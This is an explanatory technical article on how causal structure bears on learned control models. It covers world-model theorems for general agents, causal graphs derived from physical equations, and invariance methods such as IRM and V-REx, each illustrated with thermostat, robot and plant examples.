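Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, took a different route to controlled processes. Instead of changing the environment, they change the agent's goal. The environment moves from state s to state s′ with a probability P that depends on the action, and the agent sees the state in full. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as states to reach in a given order, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ)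 times the best possible. From the policy of any such agent, Richens and colleagues can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method again relies on forced choices. We could have the agent choose between two goals: that a burst of heating lifts the room from 19 to 20 °C at most k times in 100 attempts, or that it does so more than k times. If a good agent's preference flips near k = 80, the probability must be close to 0.8. The sub-goals have to form long sequences because a few attempts give only a rough estimate of a probability. For P = 0.8 and a failure rate of 0.2, the formula limits the error to at most 0.1 once the agent can handle sequences of 41 sub-goals, and to at most 0.01 at 4,001. The error falls faster for agents that rarely fail. An agent that looks only one step ahead may be optimal without its policy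 revealing anything about the probabilities.

Richens and colleagues trained agents on random movements through an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

This result applies to control, but it implies that the agent has less causal knowledge than the 2024 theorem does. The agent must know what its own actions do in an environment whose rules stay fixed, but not how variables within one time step affect each other. For example, an agent that can produce any combination of a room's air temperature and thermometer reading by working a valve doesn't have to know which causes which. That matters only when someone intervenes in a way the agent can't, by warming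 the thermometer by hand. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

The guarantee is also weak for rare events, because a small absolute error can be many times larger than the probability being estimated. The proof assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, which is false when a change is irreversible, such as a boiler bursting. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes other assumptions. It extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act partly at random, and it needs only goals that combine two different sub-goals.

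### Objections

*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a LessWrong post, praises the 2024 theorem but objects that real agents do not receive a description of each intervention and have to detect it through sensors that are themselves part of the world. One of the theorem's two authors replied in the comments that adapting without a description is strictly harder. An agent that can do this could also adapt when given the description, by ignoring it, so the theorem applies to that agent too.

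The reply is logically sound, but it doesn't show how many such agents there are. The agent choosing between A and B observes nothing before it decides, so unless someone tells it q, it cannot know when to switch, however well it understands X. The model that received only the current temperature, valve position and weather had the same problem with the open window.

The post's other main objection is to the term "world model", which suggests a component that the agent consults when it thinks. The theorem shows only that an outsider who asks the right questions can reconstruct the causal graph from the agent's answers. Similarly, economists can reconstruct a utility function from a person's consistent bets without showing that the person calculates with one. The reconstruction also depends on which variables the outsider asks about. Asking a doctor about salt intake and blood pressure would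 produce one causal graph, asking about diet and life expectancy would produce another, and neither need match how the doctor thinks.

Richens and colleagues accept much of this for their own result. They state that it proves the policy encodes a world model but does not show whether the agent uses that model to plan. So neither theorem gives an engineer reason to expect a readable causal graph in a network's weights. A causal graph can in principle be extracted from behavior, but the algorithm in Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop paper takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

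### Few interventions and poor data

The theorem of Richens and Everitt assumes low regret under interventions on all the environment's variables, a level of robustness that few engineers need. A model that has to handle only two valve positions at one outdoor temperature can store two room temperatures and nothing else about the room. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model, but their theorem does not determine which part. World models that fail under intervention are not counterexamples, since the theorem does not cover agents with high regret.

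The theorem also doesn't provide a way to train a robust model, but it does limit what training can achieve, because any method that guarantees low regret needs enough information to determine the causal structure. Richens and Everitt give the example of a classifier that predicts a label from features the label causes, as a disease causes symptoms. Even unlimited joint data on the label and features is generally consistent with either causal direction. Without further assumptions, no method can use that data alone to guarantee good predictions under interventions on the label or the features. Unlabeled features from the changed setting can help, because if an intervention on the label shifts the features, the label must be a cause of them.

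The same reasoning applies to the three days of records from the room with the proportional thermostat. No training method could turn those records alone into a model that chose well under every intervention on the valve, because we could then find the radiator's effect β from the model's choices, and the records fit any value of β.

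## How is a causal graph drawn from physics, and what does it add to a learned model?

Records from a working controller often fit many causal models equally well, so choosing between them requires other knowledge. For engineered systems, much of that knowledge already exists as equations. We can draw a causal graph from those equations and build its restrictions into a learned model. Drawing the graph is mostly mechanical. The main difficulty is that a system in motion and the same system at rest can have different graphs.

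### From equations to arrows

With the disturbance U included, the room and the thermostat of the first section obey

C dT/dt = −k(T − O) + bv + U

dv/dt = a(S − T), with v between 0 and 1

Engineers call this thermostat's rule integral action, because the valve position adds up all the past gaps between setpoint and temperature.

To draw the graph, we first separate the variables we want to explain, T and v, from the weather O, the setpoint S and the disturbance U, which come from outside the system. The equations don't determine this choice. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, give the example of a thermometer whose reading equals the room's temperature. That equation is symmetric, and it gains a causal direction only when we decide that the temperature comes from outside and the reading needs explaining.

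We then draw an arrow from one variable to another if the first appears in the equation for the second's rate of change. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, use this rule for any system of such equations. For the room, it gives the arrows from the first section plus one from U to T. The temperature also appears in the equation for its own rate of change, because a warmer room loses heat faster. The valve position does not appear in the equation for its own rate of change, which will matter once the room settles.

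The last step is to note what each intervention does to the equations:

| Intervention | Part affected | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant fixes the valve at 0.8 | Thermostat equation | Replaced by v = 0.8 |
| Portable unit holds the room at 23 °C | Heat equation | Replaced by T = 23 |
| Tenant raises the setpoint to 23 | Input S | New value, same equations |
| Trapped air halves the radiator's output | Heat equation | b halves |

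The portable unit must be able to both heat and cool. Mooij and colleagues describe such an intervention as the limiting case of a device that adds the term κ(23 − T) to the temperature's rate of change. As κ grows, this term overwhelms everything else that affects T. Some interventions replace two equations at once. In a chain of masses joined by springs, each mass has one equation for its position and one for momentum. Clamping a mass in place requires a force, which enters the momentum equation, so Mooij and colleagues treat position and momentum as a single variable.

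### What determines what once the room has settled

Many emulators predict only where a system will come to rest, which requires a second graph. In 1953, Herbert Simon introduced a method for finding it, called causal ordering. In the version that Desai and colleagues describe, we set every rate of change to zero, which leaves as many equations as unknowns. We pair each equation with a different unknown that appears in it. We then draw arrows to each unknown from everything else in its equation. Unknowns that form a loop have to be solved together, so we merge them into a block.

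The settled room has two equations:

0 = S − T

0 = −k(T − O) + bv

The thermostat's equation contains only one unknown, T, so it has to be paired with T, and the heat balance is then paired with v. The arrows now run from S to T, and from T and O to v. The temperature and the valve affect each other while the system is changing, but once it settles, the setpoint fixes the temperature and the heat balance fixes how far the valve must open to maintain it.

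At 8 °C outside with a setpoint of 20 °C, the valve settles at 12/30 = 0.4. If trapped air halves the radiator's output, b/k drops from 30 to 15 and the room starts to cool at 2 degrees an hour. The thermostat then opens the valve until it settles at 0.8 and the room is back at 20 °C. Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, call this "perfect adaptation" and show how to recognize it from graphs, without simulating the system. An emulator trained on settled states would correctly learn that the radiator's output has no effect on the settled temperature, but it could not predict the temperature in the hour after the fault.

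The thermostat's speed, a, drops out of the equations for the settled system. Desai and colleagues prove that this holds for integral control in general, as long as there are as many independent inputs as regulated quantities and no controller has reached its limit. The tuning then affects how the system moves around its resting point but not where that point is. If one thermostat controls two radiators, the setpoint still fixes the temperature, but the controller determines how the heating is divided between them.

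With a proportional thermostat, v = g(S − T), both settled equations contain both unknowns, so T and v form one block and the settled temperature depends on the gain g. A model of settled temperatures therefore needs g as an input for this thermostat but not for the integral one.

Computers can find the pairing quickly even for plants with thousands of variables. The method uses only which variables appear in which equations, so engineers have to check separately that the coefficients do not cancel out. It also assumes that the system comes to rest. Mooij and colleagues require the system to reach the same resting state from every starting point under each intervention of interest. A standard predator-prey model fails this condition because its populations oscillate forever. Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues (2016), in *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models*, point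 out that the usual resting-state models also cover only interventions that hold a variable constant. They replace each resting value with a trajectory, which extends the approach to interventions such as moving a mass back and forth in a regular rhythm.

### When the valve reaches its limit

Suppose the radiator is still at half output and it is 0 °C outside. Keeping the room at 20 °C would take a valve opening of 20/15 = 1.33, but the valve can only open to 1, so the room cools to 15 °C.

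| Outside | Radiator | Valve | Room | Room temperature depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 °C | Full output | 0.40 | 20 °C | Setpoint |
| 8 °C | Half output | 0.80 | 20 °C | Setpoint |
| 0 °C | Full output | 0.67 | 20 °C | Setpoint |
| 0 °C | Half output | 1.00 | 15 °C | Weather and radiator |

At the limit, v = 1 replaces the thermostat's equation, and the heat balance determines T. The arrows into T then come from the weather and the radiator, so raising the setpoint has no effect. With a setpoint of 20 °C, this switch happens at an outside temperature of −10 °C if the radiator works normally, and at 5 °C if it is at half output. Desai and colleagues analyze a controller that combines integral and proportional action, in which only the integral part reaches its limit. The valve still responds to the temperature, so valve and temperature form a block, as they do under a proportional thermostat.

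So the settled graph depends on the operating point. An emulator trained on settled states in mild weather would learn that the outdoor temperature doesn't affect the room, which is false in a hard frost. The two equations of motion and the valve's limits hold in both kinds of weather.

### Wrong answers from a settled model

The settled graph has no arrow from v to T. Read as an ordinary causal graph, it implies that the room stays at 20 °C when a tenant forces the valve to 0.8. At 8 °C outside with a working radiator, the room would warm to 8 + 24 = 32 °C. The prediction is wrong because the settled graph pairs v with the heat balance, so the usual rule for do(v = 0.8) deletes the heat balance and keeps the thermostat's equation, whereas the tenant disables the thermostat and leaves the heat balance unchanged.

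Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, turned this problem into a general objection. Intervening on the equations of motion and then letting the system settle can give a different answer from letting it settle and then intervening on the resulting model. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger (2021), in *Intervening and Letting Go*, defends settled models, arguing that some systems have two incompatible causal models, one for when we fix a certain variable and one for when we let it vary, and that there is no basis for preferring either. But someone building an emulator can choose between them based on the interventions it must handle. The settled graph is good enough for changes of setpoint and weather within the valve's range, but not for valve overrides.

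Mooij and colleagues avoid the error by labeling each resting equation with the variable whose rate of change it came from, since that information is otherwise lost when the rates become zero. The heat balance has the label T, and the thermostat's equation has the label v. The intervention do(v = 0.8) then removes the thermostat's equation, and the heat balance gives a temperature of 32 °C.

Sometimes even the name of the variable is not enough to specify an intervention. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, demonstrates this with a bathtub, an example from Iwasaki and Simon. Water flows in at a constant rate. At rest, the outflow equals the inflow. The outflow is also proportional to the drain's area times the square root of the pressure, and the pressure is proportional to the depth. With an inflow of 2 and all constants set to 1, the pressure and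 the depth both settle at 4. There are at least three ways to hold the depth at 1 instead:

| Method | Equation replaced | Outflow through drain | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the tub at that height so that it overflows | Outflow equals inflow | 1 | 1 |
| Disable the drain and reroute the inflow to the outflow | Drain law | 2 | 1 |
| Seal the tub at that height and fill it completely | Pressure–depth law | 2 | 4 |

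Mooij therefore includes the replaced equation in the notation for an intervention. Setting the room to 23 °C is ambiguous in the same way. When it is 8 °C outside, a tenant can bring the room to 23 °C by raising the setpoint, which opens the valve to 0.5. A portable unit can also hold the room at 23 °C, but then the thermostat, still set to 20 °C, shuts the valve completely.

Graphs inferred from records taken after a system has settled can mislead in the same way. In such records of the room, warmer settings occur with a more open valve, but warming the room with a portable unit would close the valve. Blom and Mooij show that perfect adaptation can make algorithms that infer arrows from statistical independence give those arrows misleading directions. They suggest that perfect adaptation may explain why graphs computed from protein measurements sometimes disagree with the signaling pathways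 biologists accept.

### Building the graph into a network

The simplest way to use a graph is as an input mask. Each variable gets its own predictor, which receives only that variable's direct causes. The predictor for the room's temperature would receive T, O and v, but not S. A modular model also learns the heat equation and the thermostat as separate networks. When a tenant fixes the valve in one position, we can replace the thermostat's network with a constant and keep the heat equation's network.

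Message passing suits systems with many similar parts. In a large building, one shared network could calculate the heat flow through every wall, and each room would add up the flows that reach it. A new floor plan then requires new edges but, ideally, no new training. A conservation constraint ensures that heat leaving one room arrives in the next. The network predicts one flow per wall, and the model subtracts it from one room and adds it to the other. Some climate emulators also enforce an energy balance. The most restrictive option is to keep the equation of motion and learn only its unknown terms, such as k and b. If the radiator's output isn't proportional to the valve opening, the model can learn a curve in place of bv.

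The room shows what a mask can contribute. Suppose we have settled records from the integral thermostat, collected while the setpoint and the weather varied independently and the valve stayed within its range. The temperature always equaled the setpoint, and it always equaled O + 30v. Every model of the form

T = S + λ(O + 30v − S)

therefore fits perfectly. The true equation has λ = 1. With λ = 0, the model just copies the setpoint and would predict 20 °C after a tenant forces the valve to 0.8 at 8 °C outside, 12 degrees too low. A mask that excludes S leaves λ = 1 as the only choice.

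The mask does not help if the setpoint was 20 °C throughout, because the model can use the constant 20 in place of S, and every λ fits again. The mask is unnecessary if the records include days on which someone set the valve at random, because only λ = 1 then fits, even with S as an input.

Leaving out a real arrow does more damage. If the mask wrongly excludes the weather, the estimated effect of opening the valve fully becomes

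30 Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(O))

which is 15 degrees instead of 30 when the two variances are equal. Long time steps can also make a correct graph incomplete. The setpoint does not enter the temperature's rate of change, but within an hour it moves the valve, and the valve warms the room. A model that jumps an hour ahead needs an arrow from S to T that a model with one-second steps can do without.

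### Uncertain arrows in robot models

Murillo-González, Xu and Liu (2025), in *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning*, apply masks to robots without first writing down equations. Their model, CADY, takes only the direction of time from physics, so arrows run only from the current state and action to the next state. It estimates from data which of these arrows exist. A preliminary network receives every input. An attribution method called integrated gradients then scores how much each input contributes to each output by adding up the output's sensitivity to that input along a straight path from an all-zero input to the real one. CADY converts the scores into probabilities between 0.02 and 0.98. In the final network, each state variable has its own decoder. For each prediction, the network draws a random set of arrows from these probabilities and uses it to mask the features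 sent to each decoder.

The scores reflect what the preliminary network relies on, which may not be a cause. That network could rely entirely on the setpoint if it were trained on data from the settled room. The mask also comes after a layer that can mix the inputs, so closing a connection does not necessarily exclude an input. Murillo-González and colleagues describe their approach as causally informed and do not claim that it strictly follows causal theory.

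In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, most of the estimated probabilities matched the true graph. The probability was too low for the arrow from the pole's angular velocity to the cart's velocity, which the researchers attribute to weak evidence. The equations of motion multiply this effect by the sine of the pole's angle from the vertical, so it almost vanishes while the pole is upright. Data from a well-balanced pole therefore contain little evidence of the effect, even though it matters once the pole starts to fall.

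Most tests compared CADY with PETS, an ensemble of ordinary networks. On a simulated arm that pushes objects, PETS had about 20 times as many parameters as CADY. CADY learned faster from little data, but with more data the larger models often did about as well. When one sensor froze, CADY lost less performance than PETS, by a margin of 1.6% on the cart and 6.1% on the arm. With noisy sensors, the margins were 1.2% and 13%. Using one fixed graph instead of random draws reduced CADY's performance by 3.2% on the cart and 5.8% on the arm.

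The researchers also had a simulated ground vehicle navigate with noisy position estimates. CADY completed 85.7% of runs on one route, compared with 55.7% for PETS. On a route up a steep mountain, CADY completed 27% and PETS 2.8%. In further runs that also varied a planner setting, PETS did better on the mountain at two of the higher noise levels. At one of those levels, PETS succeeded in 15% of runs and CADY in 3%.

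The test closest to an intervention multiplied the vehicle's speed and turning commands by factors that were not given to the models. CADY had the smallest errors. Its one-step error rose by 0.010 when only the turning command changed and by 0.016 when the forward speed changed. This fits the causal graph, since turning affects only the heading while forward speed affects both position coordinates. But Murillo-González and colleagues do not compare CADY with an otherwise identical network that has every connection open. Some of the benefit may come from the random masking itself, which can make a network less dependent on any single input whether or not the mask follows causes.

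### Learning the terms of an equation

Equations of motion restrict a model far more than a mask does. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics*, used them in PICR, a model of a simulated robot arm that carries objects of unknown weight. A rigid arm obeys

H(q)q̈ + c(q, q̇) + g(q) = τ

Here q is the vector of joint angles, and the dots mark their velocities and accelerations. H is the arm's inertia, c is the vector of forces that arise from its motion, g is the pull of gravity on each joint, and τ is the vector of torques. PICR learns only H and the potential energy V. The laws of mechanics then give c from H and g from the slope of V.

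A heavier object changes both H and V, so the model also has to detect the object's weight. A second network condenses the last 12 time steps of movement and torque (about a quarter of a second) into four numbers called the context. These numbers rescale and shift the internal features of the networks for H and V.

Lee and colleagues trained PICR and five other models on objects of 0.1 to 2 kg, then had the arm trace a figure eight while the object's mass rose steadily to 4 kg. The table gives each model's average error in predicting the object's position 300 milliseconds ahead. The last column shows how much of the change in acceleration each model predicted when a joint received an extra torque of 10 to 40 newton-meters in either direction, with 1 as the correct size. The change is the difference between two simulations with the same history, only one of which included the extra torque.

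| Model | Has equations of motion | Adapts to payload | Error, 0.1–2 kg | Error, 2–4 kg | Share of torque effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICR | Yes | Yes | 4.93 cm | 6.76 cm | 0.90 |
| RWM | No | Yes | 7.45 cm | 11.15 cm | 0.75 |
| CaDM | No | Yes | 6.06 cm | 11.40 cm | 0.65 |
| Neural-Fly | No | Yes | 8.05 cm | 22.27 cm | 0.84 |
| CaDeLaC | Yes | Yes | 8.75 cm | 21.41 cm | 0.17 |
| DeLaN | Yes | No | 6.96 cm | 25.78 cm | 0.35 |

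Physical structure on its own did not help much. DeLaN has the right equations but cannot detect a new payload, and it had the largest error on heavy objects. CaDeLaC has the equations and can detect a new payload, but it still did worse than RWM and CaDM, which have no equations of motion. The comparison puts CaDeLaC at a disadvantage, because it normally corrects a ready-made model of the robot, which Lee and colleagues withheld. A larger version of CaDeLaC reduced the error on heavy objects to 16.76 cm. The ranking also depends on whether models are judged by their prediction error or by how much of a torque's effect they capture. CaDM made the second-best predictions for light objects but captured only 65% of the effect, while Neural-Fly captured 84% but had larger prediction errors.

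The way context entered the equations affected error outside the training range. When Lee and colleagues supplied it as an extra input instead of using it to rescale features, the error on light objects fell slightly, to 4.45 cm, but the error on heavy ones rose to 8.49 cm. PICR was also trained with labels giving each object's mass and center of mass. Without them, the error of one trained model on heavy objects rose from 6.92 to 9.78 cm. Adding the labels to three of the other models did not bring their error down to PICR's level.

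The context seems to represent weight. When the researchers gave PICR the context of a 0.1 kg object while the arm carried 3 kg, the predicted path drifted upward as if the object were light, and the error reached 25.8 cm. PICR's estimate of gravity's pull on the shoulder joint was off by 2.15 newton-meters, compared with about 10 for DeLaN and 11 for CaDeLaC.

These results all come from one simulated arm with a firm grip. The equation has no separate friction term, so it would not describe a real arm with stiff joints exactly, though the learned terms might compensate for the difference. Lee and colleagues excluded torque pairs in which the arm reached a speed limit or the object slipped, which left 1,887 of 5,616. The torque results therefore do not cover the kind of limit that changed the room's settled graph.

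### Graphs from process diagrams

Engineers often lack complete equations for an industrial plant, but they have a diagram of its pipes, vessels, sensors and control loops. The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have used as a benchmark since the 1990s, consists of a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper. We can turn its diagram into a causal graph by drawing arrows along the pipes from each unit to the next, and from each sensor through its controller to the valve it moves. The compressor returns unreacted gas to the reactor, so the graph contains a loop even without the controllers. Closing a valve downstream also raises the pressure upstream, and a graph with arrows only in the direction of flow would omit this effect.

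The diagram may also omit common causes. Homaei, Tarif and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security*, note that flow and pressure readings in a water-treatment plant can move together because the plant switches between normal operation, backwashing and cleaning. The graph then needs a variable for the operating mode.

Homaei and colleagues built a system that infers causal graphs from plant data and uses them to detect attacks and faults. One of their test cases was a small working treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators. They report that an earlier detector, whose designers specified the causal links by hand, raised no false alarms on data from the same plant, but they object that this approach does not scale to complex systems. Their system identified the root cause of an anomaly in 78.4% of cases, compared with 48.7% for existing methods. This is evidence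 that a graph helps to trace a disturbance to its source. It is weaker evidence that a graph helps with control, because a model can identify a faulty valve without being able to predict how far the pressure will drop when an operator opens it.

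## How do invariance penalties work, and when do they fail?

Engineers without equations or a process diagram can still learn about causes by comparing environments. Environments are settings that differ in some mechanisms or distributions, such as two plants, two winters or two batches of experiments. The comparison assumes, as with the Austrian and Swiss weather stations, that the mechanism from direct causes to outcome stays fixed when something else in the system changes. A regression of the outcome on all its direct causes should then be the same in every environment.

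Invariance methods assume that a causal mechanism stays the same across environments, so they look for a relationship that is the same in every environment and treat it as the mechanism. This inference can be wrong, because a relationship may also be stable by coincidence or because no difference between the environments affects it.

### Testing every set of inputs

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed the method known as invariant causal prediction. They assume that in every environment e the outcome follows

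Yᵉ = μ + γ·Xᵉ + εᵉ

where the coefficients γ are nonzero only for some set S* of the inputs. The noise εᵉ must have the same distribution in every environment and be independent of the inputs in S*. In a linear system without hidden common causes, the direct causes of Y form such a set as long as no intervention acts on Y itself. Nobody has to know which of the other variables the interventions did act on.

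The method tests every subset of the inputs and rejects a subset if the regression coefficients, or the spread of the errors, differ between environments by more than chance would explain. Its output, Ŝ, contains the inputs common to all the subsets that pass. If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, then with at least 95% probability Ŝ contains only true causes. This is because the set of true causes passes its test with at least that probability, and when it passes, every input in Ŝ must belong to it.

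A small system shows why the intersection matters. Let X₁ cause Y and let Y cause X₂:

Y = X₁ + N

X₂ = Y + M

Suppose first that the noises N and M have variance 1 in both environments, while X₁ has variance 1 in one and 4 in the other. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Regressing Y on X₁ and X₂ together gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in both, because neither environment changes how X₂ responds to Y. Regressing Y on X₂ alone gives 2/3 in the first environment and 5/6 in the second, so the test rejects {X₂}. It also rejects the empty set, because the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5. The surviving subsets are {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}, and their intersection, {X₁}, contains only the true cause.

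Because of this caution, the method often leaves causes out. With data from a single environment, even the empty set passes the test, so the method identifies no causes. Peters and colleagues also exclude feedback loops that pass through the outcome. This rules out predicting a room's settled temperature from its valve position while a thermostat is running, although a model of the temperature's rate of change can avoid the problem.

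### From a test to a penalty

Testing subsets makes little sense when the inputs are pixels or thousands of raw sensor readings, since the causes may be combinations of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, let a network construct a representation Φ of the inputs and require one final layer w to be the best possible in every environment. Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, is the problem

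minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to: w minimizes Rᵉ(w∘Φ) for every e

Here Rᵉ is the risk, the average prediction error in environment e. With squared error, the constraint requires the average outcome for a given value of Φ to be the same in every environment. IRM therefore allows the noise in Y to vary in size between environments, which invariant causal prediction does not.

Every constraint contains a separate optimization, which makes the problem very hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues' practical version, IRMv1, treats Φ as the whole predictor and asks only whether multiplying its output by some number other than 1 would reduce the risk:

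minimize Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the predictions are already at the best scale in an environment, the derivative is zero and there is no penalty.

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalize differences in the risks themselves. Their starting point is that a shift seen between two training environments may continue further in the same direction. One can represent such a continuation by giving the second environment a weight of 2 and the first a weight of −1. If the risks are equal, this extrapolation leaves the risk unchanged. Their simpler variant, V-REx, uses the variance of the risks, and *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) gives its loss as

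Σₑ Rᵉ + λ · Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ)

V-REx also offers some protection when only the distribution of the inputs changes, a case where IRM has no advantage over plain training. But V-REx assumes that a predictor based on the mechanism will be about equally accurate in every environment.

### Two environments worked through

An example that Arjovsky and colleagues use shows how much these assumptions matter. The causal structure is the same as before, but X₁ and the noise N now both have variance s, which is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. The noise in X₂ still has variance 1.

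Regression on X₁ alone still gives a weight of 1 in both environments. Regression on both inputs gives a weight of 1/(1 + s) on X₁ and s/(1 + s) on X₂, which are 0.5 and 0.5 in the first environment and 0.2 and 0.8 in the second. The weight shifts toward X₂ because X₂ becomes more useful for predicting Y, relative to X₁, as Y gets noisier.

To calculate the IRMv1 penalty for a predictor cX₂, we need the derivative of its squared error with respect to a multiplier w, at w = 1:

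−2[2sc − (2s + 1)c²]

With c = 2/3, this is zero for s = 1, because 2/3 is the best coefficient there. For s = 4 it is −2(16/3 − 4) = −8/3, so the penalty is 64/9, or about 7.1. The same calculation for other predictors gives:

| Predictor of Y | Risk, s = 1 | Risk, s = 4 | IRMv1 penalty, total | V-REx penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores both inputs) | 2 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| X₁ | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2.25 |
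| (2/3)X₂ | 0.67 | 1.33 | 7.1 | 0.11 |
| X₂ | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.29X₁ + 0.71X₂ (pooled regression) | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.01 |

Among all linear predictors, only X₁ and the constant zero have no IRMv1 penalty in either environment. X₁ has the lower total risk, 5 compared with 10 for the constant, so IRMv1 selects X₁, the cause, if λ is large enough. If λ is below about 4.8, the pooled regression has a lower total loss than X₁. The pooled regression also predicts held-out data from the same two environments better than X₁ does, so such data would not reveal the problem.

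V-REx fails here because it penalizes X₁ for having risks of 1 and 4, although that difference comes entirely from the noise in Y and no predictor based on causes could remove it. The only linear predictor with equal risks is X₂, so a heavier penalty pushes the model from the cause, X₁, towards the effect, X₂. If someone then intervened to set X₂ to 5, the model would predict a Y of 5, while the true average would stay at 0. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx can't separate inherent noise from a poor fit, and that IRM has the advantage when some environments are noisier than others.

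The older methods do no better. Invariant causal prediction rejects all four subsets, including the correct one, because the noise in Y changes between environments. Minimizing the larger of the two risks gives weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the same as regression on the noisier environment alone. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard technical conditions, this worst-case training amounts to ordinary training with different weights on the environments, so it can only find an invariance that some weighting would also produce.

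### Stable for the wrong reason

IRMv1 succeeded in that example because the noise in Y differed between the environments. In the earlier case, where only X₁ varied, the predictor 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ has no IRMv1 penalty and a risk of 0.5 in both environments. X₁ alone also has no penalty, but its risk is 1. IRMv1 and V-REx therefore both favor the predictor that uses X₂, an effect of Y. Of the three methods, only invariant causal prediction gets the right answer, because it keeps the variables that all the stable models share instead of choosing the most accurate model. Adding an environment that changed how X₂ responds to Y would help IRMv1 and V-REx, but adding more environments that varied only X₁ would not.

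For linear models with d inputs and a representation of rank r, Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem requires at least d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments. With ten inputs, that is 19 environments for a rank of 1 and seven for a rank of 5. This can be more than necessary. In the worked example, the theorem requires three environments, but two were enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, in their linear model of classification, IRM needs more environments than there are unstable features. Otherwise, a predictor that relies on unstable features can satisfy IRM's constraint exactly and still have a lower risk than the invariant predictor.

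Even with enough environments, an invariance penalty can fail to distinguish a cause from an effect if the parameters take particular values. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, describe a case in which the cause X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 0.5, and the effect is X₂ = kY + unit noise, with k = 0.5 in one environment and k = 2 in the other. Regressing Y on X₂ gives the coefficient k/(k² + 1), which is 0.4 in both environments. The predictors X₁ and 0.4X₂ both have zero IRMv1 penalty, and each has risks that add up to 1, so their losses are equal for any λ. The spread of their errors does distinguish them, since the risk of 0.4X₂ falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while that of X₁ stays at 0.5. This coincidence requires the two values of k to be exact reciprocals, and Gu and colleagues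 note that interventions on the inputs almost never produce such coincidences by chance.

The simplification that turns IRM into IRMv1 causes a more serious problem. The full constraint requires that no function of the prediction could improve it in any environment, but IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying the prediction by a constant would improve it. Arjovsky and colleagues saw that some non-invariant predictors pass this weaker check and asked whether the risk term would always eliminate them. Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that the risk term does not always eliminate them, even on very simple problems with unlimited data.

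In a constructed example, a valve is open (+1) or closed (−1) equally often. A limit switch on the valve is wrong 10% of the time in every plant. A flow sensor is wrong 10% of the time in plant A and 20% in plant B. In plant C, the flow sensor is wired backwards, so it is wrong 90% of the time. One predictor uses only the switch and outputs 0.8 when it reads open and −0.8 when it reads closed. Another uses both devices. When the switch reads open, it outputs 0.956 if the flow sensor agrees and 0.294 if it disagrees. When the switch reads closed, the corresponding outputs are −0.956 and −0.294.

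| Predictor | Risk, plant A | Risk, plant B | Risk, plant C | IRMv1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch only | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 in all three |
| Switch and flow sensor | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0 in all three |

On plants A and B, the IRMv1 objective is lower for the second predictor than for the first at every λ, but the second predictor fails in plant C. It also violates the full IRM constraint, because when only the switch indicates "open", the true average is 0 in plant A and 0.38 in plant B, so no single output is right for both. Adding plants that differ only in the flow sensor's error rate would not create an IRMv1 penalty, because the penalty is zero at every error rate.

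Nonlinear representations weaken the guarantees further. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that IRM's main theorem applies only when both the representation and the final layer are linear, and Arjovsky and colleagues said they had been unable to prove a nonlinear version. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed why one is hard to prove. A flexible network can behave like the invariant predictor on nearly all the training data and like an ordinary predictor elsewhere. Such a network almost perfectly satisfies the constraint but fails in any environment that differs enough from the training ones, which is where IRM was supposed to help.

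### Benchmarks then and now

Benchmark results in 2021 were equally discouraging. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a collection of image-classification datasets that each contain several environments, and found that carefully tuned plain training did as well as specialized methods, including IRM. IRM also had no consistent advantage on WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts.

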